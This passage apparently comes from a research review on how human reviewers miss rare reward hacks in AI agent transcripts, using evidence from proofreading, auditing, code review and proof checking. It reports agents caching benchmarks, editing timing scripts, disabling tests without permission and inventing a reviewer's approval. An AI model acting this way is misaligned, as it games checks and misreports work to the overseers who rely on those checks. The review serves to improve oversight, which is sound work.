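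For such a team, the total number of flags could be misleading. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 transcripts a month, including 100 clear hacks and 200 narrow fixes, and flag 90% of the hacks and 20% of the fixes, for a total of 130 flags. A better model then produces only 10 clear hacks but still 200 narrow fixes, and reviewers now flag 70% of the hacks and 40% of the fixes, for a total of 87 flags. Flags have fallen by a third, but clear hacks have fallen by 90%, and the miss rate for clear hacks has risen from 10% to 30%. The team would underestimate how much the model had improved and would have no sign that its reviewers were missing a larger share of the remaining hacks.

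## Proofreading and financial auditing: evidence on rare errors and fraud

Proofreaders look for mistakes in text that is mostly correct, and auditors look for fraud in accounts that are mostly honest. Both jobs are closer to transcript review than X-ray screening is, because people have to read and interpret the evidence. An old proofreading experiment varied how common typing errors were, but there seems to be no comparable test with errors of meaning. In most research on auditors, participants are told how rare fraud is but don't experience that rarity themselves.

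### Rare typing errors

Ahr (1959), in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, gave 216 students a 15-page text about Canada and asked them to mark every typographical error in a single reading. Ahr had planted the errors at random places by leaving out a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters or typing a wrong one. The students were in six groups of 36, each with a different number of errors. These are the results for the first ten pages:

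| Errors per five pages | Errors found | False marks per reader |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 15 | 78% | 3.4 |
| 30 | 86% | 6.4 |
| 60 | 85% | 4.8 |
| 120 | 79% | 5.2 |

Readers missed 29% of the errors when there was about one per page, and 14% when there were six. If a page held 300 words, errors would have risen from 0.4% to 2% of words. But detection fell at the highest density, perhaps because readers' attention lapsed briefly after each error they found, or because stopping so often made the job longer and more tiring.

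Ahr thought that readers who come across few errors expect few, and so become less ready to see them. A stricter criterion for marking errors doesn't explain the number of false marks very well on its own. If it had lowered detection from 86% to 71%, false marks should have dropped from 6.4 per reader to about one (again assuming 300 words per page), but there were still five. Less careful reading fits better, since someone who skims a tenth of the text would make roughly a tenth fewer correct marks and a tenth fewer false ones. But false marks varied a lot between neighbouring groups, and some probably came from readers who were unsure how to spell a word.

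Results from the last five pages weaken the case somewhat. Ahr changed the number of errors in those pages to 6, 30 or 120, and readers found 75%, 74% and 80% of them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Readers who had earlier seen at least 30 errors per five pages found 79%, compared with 74% for the others. This difference also narrowly missed significance, so earlier experience may have affected detection, but this is unproven.

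Ahr also describes a 1956 study in which Weldon and colleagues asked people to check dial settings. They found about 81% of the wrong settings when 1.7% of all settings were wrong, and at least 95% when 13% or more were wrong. These two experiments suggest that rarity can increase misses in routine checking, including of text.

### Errors of meaning

A reader can often see a spelling error in the word itself. Mouthaan and Vitello explain in *What impacts success in proofreading* (2022) that to find an error of meaning, the reader has to remember earlier parts of the text, interpret them and fit them together. The cached benchmark is like an error of meaning, since every line of its code may be correct.

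Some of the errors in Ahr's study turned one word into another, such as "cone" for "come", so readers needed the context to find them. But Ahr didn't report these separately, and no study seems to have varied how common such errors are. The closest studies show how understanding a text affects what people notice in it. Mouthaan and Vitello report that proofreaders find it harder to detect a wrong word when it sounds like the right one, such as "too" for "to". Readers also tend to skim or skip common and predictable words.

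In *The effect of prose context on visual search for letters* (Schindler, 1978), 200 students circled a given letter in normal passages and in passages with the word order scrambled. In words that carry much of the meaning, students missed 2.8% of the target letters in normal prose and 3.4% in scrambled prose. In words such as "of" and "the", they missed 13.7% in normal prose and 11.1% in scrambled prose. Telling students to ignore the meaning and search letter by letter made no detectable difference. A transcript reviewer following an agent's plan may similarly miss a detail that seems unimportant to that plan, such as how a loop chooses its inputs.

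In *Proofreading familiar text*, readers found spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. A reviewer who has read 40 attempts at the same task might therefore notice an odd line more easily than a newcomer, even while expecting fewer problems.

Reviewers probably can't judge reliably how much they miss. In *Metacognition and proofreading* (2019), people estimated before reading what percentage of errors they would find, and estimated afterward what percentage they had found. They were overconfident overall.

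### Auditors who are told how rare fraud is

In experiments on base rates, auditors typically learn how common fraud is, read a piece of evidence and estimate a probability. *Auditors' Use of Base Rate Evidence* (Karayan, Burrowes and Hulme, 2014) describes a 1981 example by Joyce and Biddle in which fraud affected 1% or 19% of companies, and a test caught 80% of frauds but also flagged 4% or 20% of clean companies. The third column below shows the correct answers from Bayes' theorem, which combines a base rate with new evidence. The fourth column shows the answers someone would get by ignoring the base rate and assuming that fraud and honesty were equally likely before the test.

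| Companies with fraud | Clean companies flagged | Chance that a flagged company has fraud | Answer if base rate is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 95% |
| 1% | 20% | 4% | 80% |
| 19% | 4% | 82% | 95% |
| 19% | 20% | 48% | 80% |

Auditors gave lower probabilities of fraud when fraud was rarer, but they adjusted far less than Bayes' theorem requires. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. When fraud is rare, base-rate neglect should make auditors too suspicious of a flagged company, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

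The size of this bias seems to depend on how the problem is presented, and some studies have found that auditors rely too much on base rates. Karayan and colleagues report an experiment in which 50 auditors received equivalent evidence in two forms. On average, the auditors put the probability that a company had overstated the money customers owed it at 45% with one form and 37% with the other (p = .10). The form made almost no difference for overstated inventory, and the experiment is weak evidence overall that presentation matters.

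Better evidence comes from a study of 150 auditors, *Improving Auditors' Fraud Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Kochetova-Kozloski, Messier and Eilifsen, 2011). Some auditors worked with probabilities and others with frequencies (counts of cases). In the first row of the table, for example, 10 of 1,000 companies have fraud. The test flags 8 of them and about 40 of the 990 clean companies, so about 8 of the 48 flagged companies have fraud. Most people find this easier than multiplying percentages. Auditors who used frequencies came closer to the correct answers on both a fraud problem and a medical one. On the fraud problem, frequencies helped most when the base rate was 1%, the lowest of the three tested.

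More accurate estimates of the chance of fraud could lead auditors to miss more of it. If they had been overestimating that chance, they would flag fewer companies after correcting their estimates.

Irrelevant evidence can distort these judgments too. Hackenbrack found that auditors judged fraud risk less extremely when they saw irrelevant facts alongside relevant ones, which is called the dilution effect. In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) had auditors judge relevant evidence first, then judge again after seeing irrelevant evidence. Giving answers as frequencies reduced dilution but didn't eliminate it, and helped most when the irrelevant facts made the company look good. Agent transcripts contain plenty of similarly flattering material, such as tidy comments and confident summaries. Making reviewers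 accountable for their verdicts might not help, because Hoffman and Patton found dilution whether or not auditors were accountable.

### Announced rates and experienced rates

Base-rate neglect and the low-prevalence effect can coexist because they arise in different situations. In the auditing problems, the auditor interprets a warning sign that someone has already pointed out, whereas a person searching for a rare target has to find the sign first, after many cases without one.

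*Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021) describes an experiment in which Lau and Huang told people that targets would appear on 50% or 10% of trials, and independently set the true rate to 50% or 10%. Errors followed the true rate, not the announced one, but van der Horst and colleagues point out that people may not have believed the announcement.

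They also cite an experiment by Godwin and colleagues as evidence that expectations matter. People searched displays that alternated between a high and a low chance of containing a target. In one condition, the target was the same colour throughout, so the frequent targets kept people practised at recognising the rare ones. Rarity still had an effect, but a smaller one than when the rare target had its own colour. Both expectation and recent practice therefore seem to contribute. But these people learned from the displays themselves what to expect, so the result doesn't show that an announcement would have worked.

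Van der Horst and colleagues told 422 Dutch people that a third, half or two thirds of the next banknotes would be counterfeit, though it was always half. When people expected more counterfeits, they caught more of them but also rejected more genuine notes. The evidence for a change in response bias was only suggestive (p = .09). A repeat with 66 students, who could look at each note for as long as they liked, found a significant change in bias, and sensitivity changed too.

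The announcements may have had some effect partly because people couldn't check them. In the first experiment, sensitivity (d′) for notes without added design elements was only 0.4, and people learned their scores only at the end. Someone who can barely tell counterfeits from genuine notes has little way of noticing that the announced rate is wrong. Transcript reviewers who face subtle hacks and get no feedback may be in a similar position, so a manager's claim about the hack rate could influence them more than it would someone looking for obvious targets.

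Experience can also make rare events seem rarer than they are. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated that observers judge prevalence from roughly their last 48 trials. If transcript reviewers did the same at 1% prevalence, they would find no hacks in their last 48 transcripts 62% of the time, even if they never missed one.

A reviewer could therefore be too suspicious of flagged transcripts and too trusting of unflagged ones. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain hacks, and an automated monitor flags 80% of those and 4% of clean transcripts. A flagged transcript then has a 17% chance of containing a hack, but a reviewer who neglects the base rate may feel almost certain that it does. The same reviewer may skim the unflagged transcripts because the last 50 were fine.

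### Telling auditors what to look for

*Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a cue helps auditors notice fraud. The researchers recruited 31 auditors with an average of about 24 years' experience. Each auditor judged four companies from their financial statements and about five minutes of the chief executive's answers to analysts. The companies came from a pool of ten, and the researchers told the auditors that half the pool had committed fraud. They also told some auditors that people often feel uncomfortable when they lie, and that signs of this discomfort can reveal deception.

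| | Fraud companies flagged | Clean companies flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 43% | 17% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| With the cue | 70% | 28% | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The often-quoted rise from 43% to 70% covers only the companies with fraud. Across all companies, accuracy rose from 63% to about 71%. When calculated from the pooled rates, the change is mostly in the criterion (c), with a smaller gain in sensitivity. These figures are rough because each percentage comes from only about 30 judgments, and the rise in false alarms was not statistically significant.

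Hobson and colleagues argue that the cue did more than make auditors suspicious, and their sentence-level analysis supports this. Within the fraud companies, auditors with the cue marked 32% of the fraud-related sentences as suspicious, while auditors without it marked 21%. Both groups marked about 15% of the unrelated sentences, so the cue seems to have helped auditors find the passages related to the fraud.

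The sample favoured the cue, however. From the companies that met their other criteria, the researchers chose eight of the ten because an earlier measurement had found much more discomfort in the fraudulent executives' voices than in the honest ones'. For the other two, they chose companies with the reverse pattern. The cue would probably be less reliable in an ordinary set of companies.

The auditors without the cue were also surprisingly trusting, judging only 31% of the companies fraudulent even though they knew that half were. Years of mostly honest clients could explain this, and Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggested a similar explanation for the medical professionals who were strict from the start. Hobson and colleagues emphasise incentives instead. Auditors who investigate suspicions can get lower performance ratings, and a firm that exposes a fraud can lose the client. In a University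 of Illinois news release, co-author Mark Peecher says that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none and learn over time not to raise false alarms. Rarity and incentives would both make auditors less likely to report fraud, so this study can't show how much each contributed.

It also can't show whether the cue would work when fraud is rare. Hobson and colleagues avoided a low fraud rate because, at 1%, only about one of their 124 judgments would have involved a fraudulent company. Even if the rates in the table stayed the same at that level of fraud, which is optimistic, the cue would add many false alarms. Among 10,000 companies, auditors with the cue would find 70 of the 100 frauds instead of 43, but they would also wrongly flag about 2,770 clean companies instead of 1,680. About 2.5% of flags would be correct with or without the cue.

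Those rates might change over time. An auditor who looks for discomfort in dozens of honest executives could stop looking, or start to read ordinary hesitation as guilt. A transcript reviewer told to "check whether the timing script repeats its inputs" has something more definite to check, as does a code reviewer prompted to look for security flaws. The instruction would probably help with the cached benchmark at first, but the reviewer might apply it less carefully after a hundred scripts with nothing wrong.

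## Code and proofs: how reviewers miss planted errors

Code reviewers and proof checkers, like transcript reviewers, have to work out whether each step does what it is supposed to do. No experiment seems to have varied how common errors are in either kind of work. But researchers have often planted errors at high rates, and reviewers still missed many of them, so rarity can't explain those misses. The reviewers may have understood the material too poorly or tested it in the wrong way, and either problem could also make people miss reward hacks, however common the hacks are.

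### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with the help of a coding agent. In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up members' charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass some automatic checks before they handed it in, and they were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

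The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks and visibly failed the checks in another third. In the remaining third, it passed the checks but contained a defect, called a silent defect. In the refund task, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. More careful checking probably accounts for some of this difference, but repairing a defect also takes time.

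Few participants did no checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each person did before handing in the code, which shows where the 43 failures occurred:

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
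| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which cover 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. More persistence might have led some of them to a better test, so quitting early may have contributed. But rerunning the supplied example ten times would not have revealed the missing refunds. The last four failures aren't misses in the sense used here, because the participants saw the problem. That leaves 39 misses, or 55% of the silent defects.

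Defects were far too common in this experiment for their rarity to explain most of the misses. Many participants may still have expected few defects, believing that coding agents usually get short tasks right. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks, then saw how their solutions had done and resolved 51% in the second round. About 92% of attempts in each round included some extra checking, but in the second round participants aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. One participant said that the feedback made them suspect a trap. Participants may have improved because they expected more defects or because they had practiced. Even in the second round, when they had good reason to expect silent defects, they left nearly half of them unresolved.

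Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a harder defect in a function that merged overlapping classes. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the function also merged classes that ran back to back. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 in both tasks. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

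Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Transcript reviewers who feel sure of a verdict may therefore learn more by asking themselves what they checked.

### Low sensitivity when half the items are wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* scored whether people fixed defects, which gives no false-alarm rate and so no estimate of sensitivity (d′). *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that does allow such an estimate. In it, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition the function's output must meet. Half of the assertions were wrong.

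Such mistakes can be subtle. One faulty assertion was for a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. It compared only numbers with different values, so it did not count two identical numbers as close.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. If the wrong assertions are the targets, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.3. These estimates are rough because they pool different people. The programmers were somewhat reluctant to call an assertion wrong, but their main problem was that they could barely tell wrong assertions from correct ones. They were about equally confident in both cases.

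Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and they made programmers more confident than having no explanation did. Agent transcripts contain many such explanations, and an agent that has cached a benchmark may sincerely describe the cache as an optimisation.

Working developers also take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said of the tests and checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Reviewers who take this shortcut would miss most reward hacks, since most reward hacks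 pass their tests.

### After a visible failure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, recent experience may have affected whether participants resolved silent defects. They resolved 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success can undo that effect.

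If so, rarity would increase misses because fewer transcripts would come right after a blatant hack. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of subtle hacks immediately after seeing a blatant one and 9% at other times. They would catch about 30% of subtle hacks if half of all transcripts followed a blatant hack, but just over 9% if only 1% did.

There are several reasons to doubt the result. The 11 tasks came from only six people, for whom the silent defect always came last in a round of three. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, although the result remained significant after adjusting for this (p = .020). Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a success only returned people to their usual care, they should have resolved about 39% of the later defects too. The six people resolved 9%, which suggests that they were unusually poor at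 the task or unlucky.

The overall figures also imply that participants resolved 14 silent defects after a visible failure, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing one belonged to the smaller group, the comparison would be 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .14 on Fisher's exact test). The idea is plausible and fits the evidence from visual search that people judge prevalence from recent trials, but this experiment adds little support for it.

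### Looking for something else

Reviewers can also miss an error because they are reading for another purpose. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line change to a Java program. The change contained two planted security flaws. It wrote users' personal details to a log file if the database returned an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

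Of the 33 developers who received no special instructions, one (3%) found the logging flaw and seven (21%) found the use of MD5. Among the 41 who were told to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the use of MD5. Adding a checklist with items about both flaws made no significant difference, even when the researchers cut it to seven items that were all relevant to the change.

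The flaws were equally common in every group, so the instruction must have changed what reviewers looked for, what they expected to find, or how readily they reported a suspicion. The study counted only whether they found the planted flaws, so part of the improvement may have come from reporting suspicions more readily. But many developers in the first group said they had been thinking about other things, such as the code's structure and readability. Others said they didn't know enough about security.

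A reviewer asked whether an agent "did a good job" might approve a benchmark speedup that came from caching results. Asking instead whether the speedup would hold on new inputs might help the reviewer catch the problem, at least until a long run of clean transcripts made them less careful.

A single example can direct reviewers' attention to similar bugs. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers each reviewed one of two code changes. One change contained two instances of a bug that would crash the program if another part of the code passed it an empty value, a problem that reviewers often leave others to handle. Some reviewers saw a colleague's comment pointing out the first instance. Of these, 13 of 21 found the second, compared with 2 of 17 who saw no comment.

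The comment may have made reviewers more likely to miss a different kind of bug in the same code. Of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment, 14 found that bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who saw no comment. This difference was not significant (p = .28), but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real one. In the other code change, the comment concerned a bug that reviewers normally look for, and it had no clear effect on whether they found either kind of bug.

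Spadini and colleagues interpret such comments as reminders. If hacks are common, reviewers get these reminders from the transcripts, and seeing an unusual trick in one transcript prepares them to recognise it in the next. Someone has to provide the reminders deliberately if hacks are rare.

### Flaws that people miss even after a warning

Telling reviewers that a flaw is there should help if they missed it because they didn't expect one, but much less if they don't understand why the code is wrong. An experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* comes close to testing this.

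Researchers asked 146 developers to review a program for managing employees' vacation days. One version allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command where the program expects ordinary text. The other let employees buy a negative number of vacation days, so the company would pay them instead of charging them. Both versions failed to check what the user had entered. After the first review, the researchers told developers that the code contained a security flaw and invited those who hadn't found it to look again.

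| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it only after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative vacation days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning put the probability of a flaw at 100%, a much stronger signal than any realistic change in prevalence. Only seven of the 52 people who had missed the vacation-day flaw then found it, which suggests that expecting a flaw would have prevented few of those misses. But nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection, which has a familiar pattern, found it on the second look.

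The experiment may underestimate the effect of a warning. The participants were volunteers, and some probably put little effort into the second review. Some of those who missed the vacation-day flaw thought the researchers meant a different bug in the code. But nobody reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 later discoveries may have come from the second reading alone.

The edited timing script resembles SQL injection because a reviewer who expects cheating recognizes an edit to the timer as a sign of it. The cached benchmark is more like the negative vacation days, because each line looks reasonable and the reviewer has to imagine the inputs that would make the code misbehave.

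Code reviews at work show a similar pattern, although the evidence is less direct. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) searched 404,878 reviews from the Chromium OS project and found 516 that had caught a security defect and 374 that had missed one. Known security defects appeared in about one review in 450. The two groups came from different searches, so 374 out of 890 is not a miss rate.

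Reviewers caught all 53 defects that involved a function known to be dangerous, and 71 of the 75 in which the program failed to release a resource such as memory. They caught only 9 of the 81 in which the program failed to check a user's input, and 3 of the 65 in which it used a resource after its release or expiry. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers catch defects they can recognise from a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program.

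The researchers' search method probably exaggerates these differences. They found the defects that reviewers had caught by searching the comments for words such as "overflow" and "race" and the names of some dangerous functions, which made certain kinds of catches easier to find. The missed defects came from a list of bugs that someone later discovered and fixed, so harmless ones may be missing. Even so, the search is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 100% and 5%.

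The odds that reviewers caught a defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was meant to fix a bug, perhaps because they expected problems. People who had done more reviews were more likely to miss defects. They may have come to expect clean code, or they may have been given the hardest changes.

### Mistakes in proofs and papers

A proof is in one way easier to judge than a transcript, because the whole argument is supposed to be on the page. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates to judge six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three that contained clear mistakes, but the students did not, although the two groups took about the same total time. Earlier studies had found that undergraduates were close to guessing on such tasks.

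In eye-tracking data, the students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, whose eyes moved more often between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out why each line followed from the one before. A transcript reviewer could make a similar mistake by reading the agent's code closely without asking whether the speedup follows from it, and more time might not help such a reviewer much.

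Mathematicians also read quite steadily. On average, they first looked at a proof's last line halfway through their time on it. Specialists can tell something about a mammogram at a glance, but the mathematicians showed no sign of a quick first pass. A change in first impressions is one proposed cause of misses in visual search, and these results make it less likely to work the same way in proofs or transcripts.

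Six of the mathematicians accepted one of the proofs and six rejected it. Some objected to its unstated assumptions, which others may have considered acceptable. Reviewers also disagree like this about reward hacks, and such disagreements limit how well any reviewer can score.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains human judgments of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that the judges considered 43% of the proofs correct and that human accuracy was 90.4%. So people can judge this kind of reasoning well when they expect flaws, which were present in more than half of these proofs. But even judges this accurate could miss most flaws if flaws were rare. A judge who was right about 90.4% of both sound and flawed proofs would have a d′ of 2.6. If only 1% of proofs were flawed and both kinds of error were equally bad, this judge would miss about two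 thirds of the flawed proofs when using the best criterion.

In other recent work, people mainly check errors that an AI has already flagged. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the researchers checked all 29 AI-written proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong, and confirmed 26 of the errors. They also checked a random sample of 18 from the 371 proofs that the judge had classified as taking a different route from the human proof. Even if all 18 were sound, as many as 15% of the 371 could still contain errors. The researchers saw the judge's report with each proof, so their judgments weren't independent of it.

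Reviewers of scientific papers miss many errors, even in papers full of them. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* on papers that each contained nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and 2.7 and 3.0 in two later papers. Short training courses made little difference. A Cochrane review of ten studies similarly concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

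Reviewers may have missed some errors because they stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But those who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, so many of them apparently missed serious problems even though they had no such reason to stop.

Errors that survive peer review aren't always rare either. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human experts confirmed 263 of them, or more than four per paper. Some would have made little difference to the results, and the experts sometimes disagreed about which were substantive. Peer reviewers may also have noticed some and considered them too minor to mention.

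### How a low ceiling can hide a prevalence effect

If reviewers can't recognise many of the hacks, rarity can add fewer misses. In the class-merging task, one of 12 people (8%) fixed the defect. If reviewers catch only 8% of one kind of hack when hacks are common, rarity can lower that rate by at most eight percentage points, and a small experiment would probably detect no change.

The problem also arises when reviewers can recognise some hacks but not others. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 for the hacks they can recognise, and the rest look the same to them as clean transcripts. They will still flag a few of the unrecognisable hacks, at the same rate as they flag clean transcripts. If rarity raises c from 0 to 1, their miss rate changes as follows.

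| Hacks the reviewer can recognise | Misses when hacks are common | Misses when hacks are rare | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 50% | 34 points |
| 40% | 57% | 79% | 22 points |
| 10% | 77% | 93% | 16 points |

The reviewer becomes stricter by the same amount in every row, but misses increase less with each row. With 40 judgments of hacked transcripts at each prevalence, an experiment would detect the increase about 94% of the time in the first row and about 57% of the time in the second. These percentages assume that the judgments are independent, so they are too high if the same people make several of them. An experimenter who used mostly very subtle hacks could therefore find no significant effect and wrongly conclude that rarity doesn't matter.

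False alarms would help reveal the change. In the second row, the usual formulas give a criterion that rises from 0.6 to 1.4, which is close to the true shift. But they also give a d′ that rises from 0.8 to 1.2, even though the reviewer is no better at recognising hacks. Mixing recognisable and unrecognisable hacks can create an apparent change in sensitivity when only the criterion has moved.

### How it can imitate one

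Hacks that are hard to recognise can also make rarity seem to cause misses when it doesn't. Suppose an agent produces 60 blatant hacks and 40 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the blatant hacks and 20% of the subtle ones. They miss 38% overall. The developer then improves the tests, which eliminates 55 of the blatant hacks. Reviewers now miss 72% of the 45 remaining hacks. The miss rate has nearly doubled as hacks have become less than half as common, but reviewers still catch the same share of each kind.

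This could easily happen, because automated checks tend to remove the hacks that are easiest to recognise. A company that compared its miss rates before and after improving those checks might blame complacency and try to make its reviewers more suspicious. That would mainly produce false alarms, whereas teaching them how caches can exploit a benchmark might help them catch some of the remaining hacks.

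Reviewers who see few hacks get little practice at recognising them, which could produce a similar pattern, as it may have done in the phishing experiments. Rarity would then cause misses by limiting what reviewers know, rather than by raising their criterion or making them quit early. Regularly showing reviewers examples of hacks might solve this problem, even if hacks remained rare in the transcripts they review.

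Poor understanding could strengthen an ordinary prevalence effect, because a reviewer with weak evidence has to rely heavily on what they expect. The programmers who judged assertions had a d′ of about 0.6 and missed half of the wrong ones when half were wrong. If only 10% had been wrong and both kinds of error were equally bad, their best criterion would have been about 3.5, which means flagging almost nothing. So a reviewer who half suspects that the cache exploits the benchmark may let it pass if hacks are rare. But a reviewer who never realises that the timing script repeats its input will probably miss the hack however common such hacks are.

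## Reward hacks in agent transcripts: what has been measured

Published rates of reward hacking range from about one transcript in a thousand to more than half, depending on the task, how researchers chose the transcripts and what they counted as a hack. But human readers have mostly judged collections in which at least half of the transcripts contained the behaviour in question. Nobody seems to have measured how many hacks people miss when hacks are rare.

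### How rare reward hacks are

The lowest rate is 0.09%, or four confirmed hacks in 4,352 trajectories, from the Accio Team's latest audit of its own model. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes the training of this model, Occamy-1.0, which is for office work such as updating customer records and editing files. Hacks include actions such as tampering with what the grader sees, but not ordinary mistakes. Automatic detectors first look for warning signs, such as a high reward after little work. Each trajectory is then reviewed in context, and every suspicious case gets a second, independent review. The team confirms a hack only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

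All four hacks came from repeated attempts at the same task, so they are closer to one event than to four. Without that task the rate would have been zero, and a few more tasks with similar flaws could have multiplied it. The team had earlier found that agents could get answers from grading files exposed too soon, and it now adds those files only after the agent has finished. The rate therefore describes a system that had already been repaired. At 0.09%, a reviewer who takes ten minutes per transcript would need about 180 hours, on average, to come across one hack.

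Ordinary use of coding agents seems to produce more misbehaviour, though not all of it is reward hacking. *SWE-chat* is a growing dataset of 6,000 sessions from open-source developers, with 355,000 agent tool calls. For a 2026 measurement, a language model judged 8,600 real sessions against a written rubric, some from this dataset and some from one organisation's own work. In about 2% of sessions, the agent severely weakened a check on its work without permission, for example by disabling tests. In about 2%, it severely oversold what it had done, for example by inventing a reviewer's approval. Exaggerating in a summary may not be reward hacking, since it doesn't necessarily game a measure the way disabling a failing test does.

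One developer accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that developer's sessions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break, which many other sessions lacked. Reward hacks can therefore be rare because agents had few opportunities to cheat or because they seldom took them.

Reward-hacking rates are much higher when researchers deliberately plant shortcuts in the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks of this kind. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it. Two language models judged the runs, and 57.1% of their judgments were that the agent had hacked. The rate was 82.5% on the shared-source task and 16.3% on another.

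Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026, *HACKTRACE*) studied a large set of programming attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small model, and labelled about 20% as containing a shortcut. They counted edited tests and hard-coded answers as shortcuts even when these failed to fool the grader.

| Setting | What counts | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of an office-work model (Accio Team) | An action that demonstrably manipulated the evaluation | 0.09% |
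| Real coding sessions | Severe weakening of a check without permission | About 2% |
| Small model on programming problems (Jiang and colleagues) | Any attempted shortcut in the final files | About 20% |
| Tasks with planted shortcuts (Prasad and colleagues) | A final solution that exploits a shortcut | 57% |

The hack rate also depends on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a solution that fails them hasn't earned the reward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions pass and 20 of those are hacks. The hack rate is then 20%, but for a reviewer who reads all 1,000 solutions, only 2% are successful hacks.

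Instructions not to hack vary in how well they work. When Prasad and colleagues warned agents against such shortcuts, the hack rate fell by only about six percentage points. But in preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when told not to. They had trouble collecting enough varied examples for HackBench, their benchmark of 169 hacked transcripts, so they inserted hacks into 128 of the transcripts.

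The rate of hacking can also change quickly during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a language-model grader with a planted weakness, such as a bonus for self-praise. Hacking took hold in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, it then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Someone reading such a run in order would see mostly honest outputs for a long time and then, fairly suddenly, many hacks, which they might be slow to recognise after getting used to honest work.

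### Why MALT does not give a base rate

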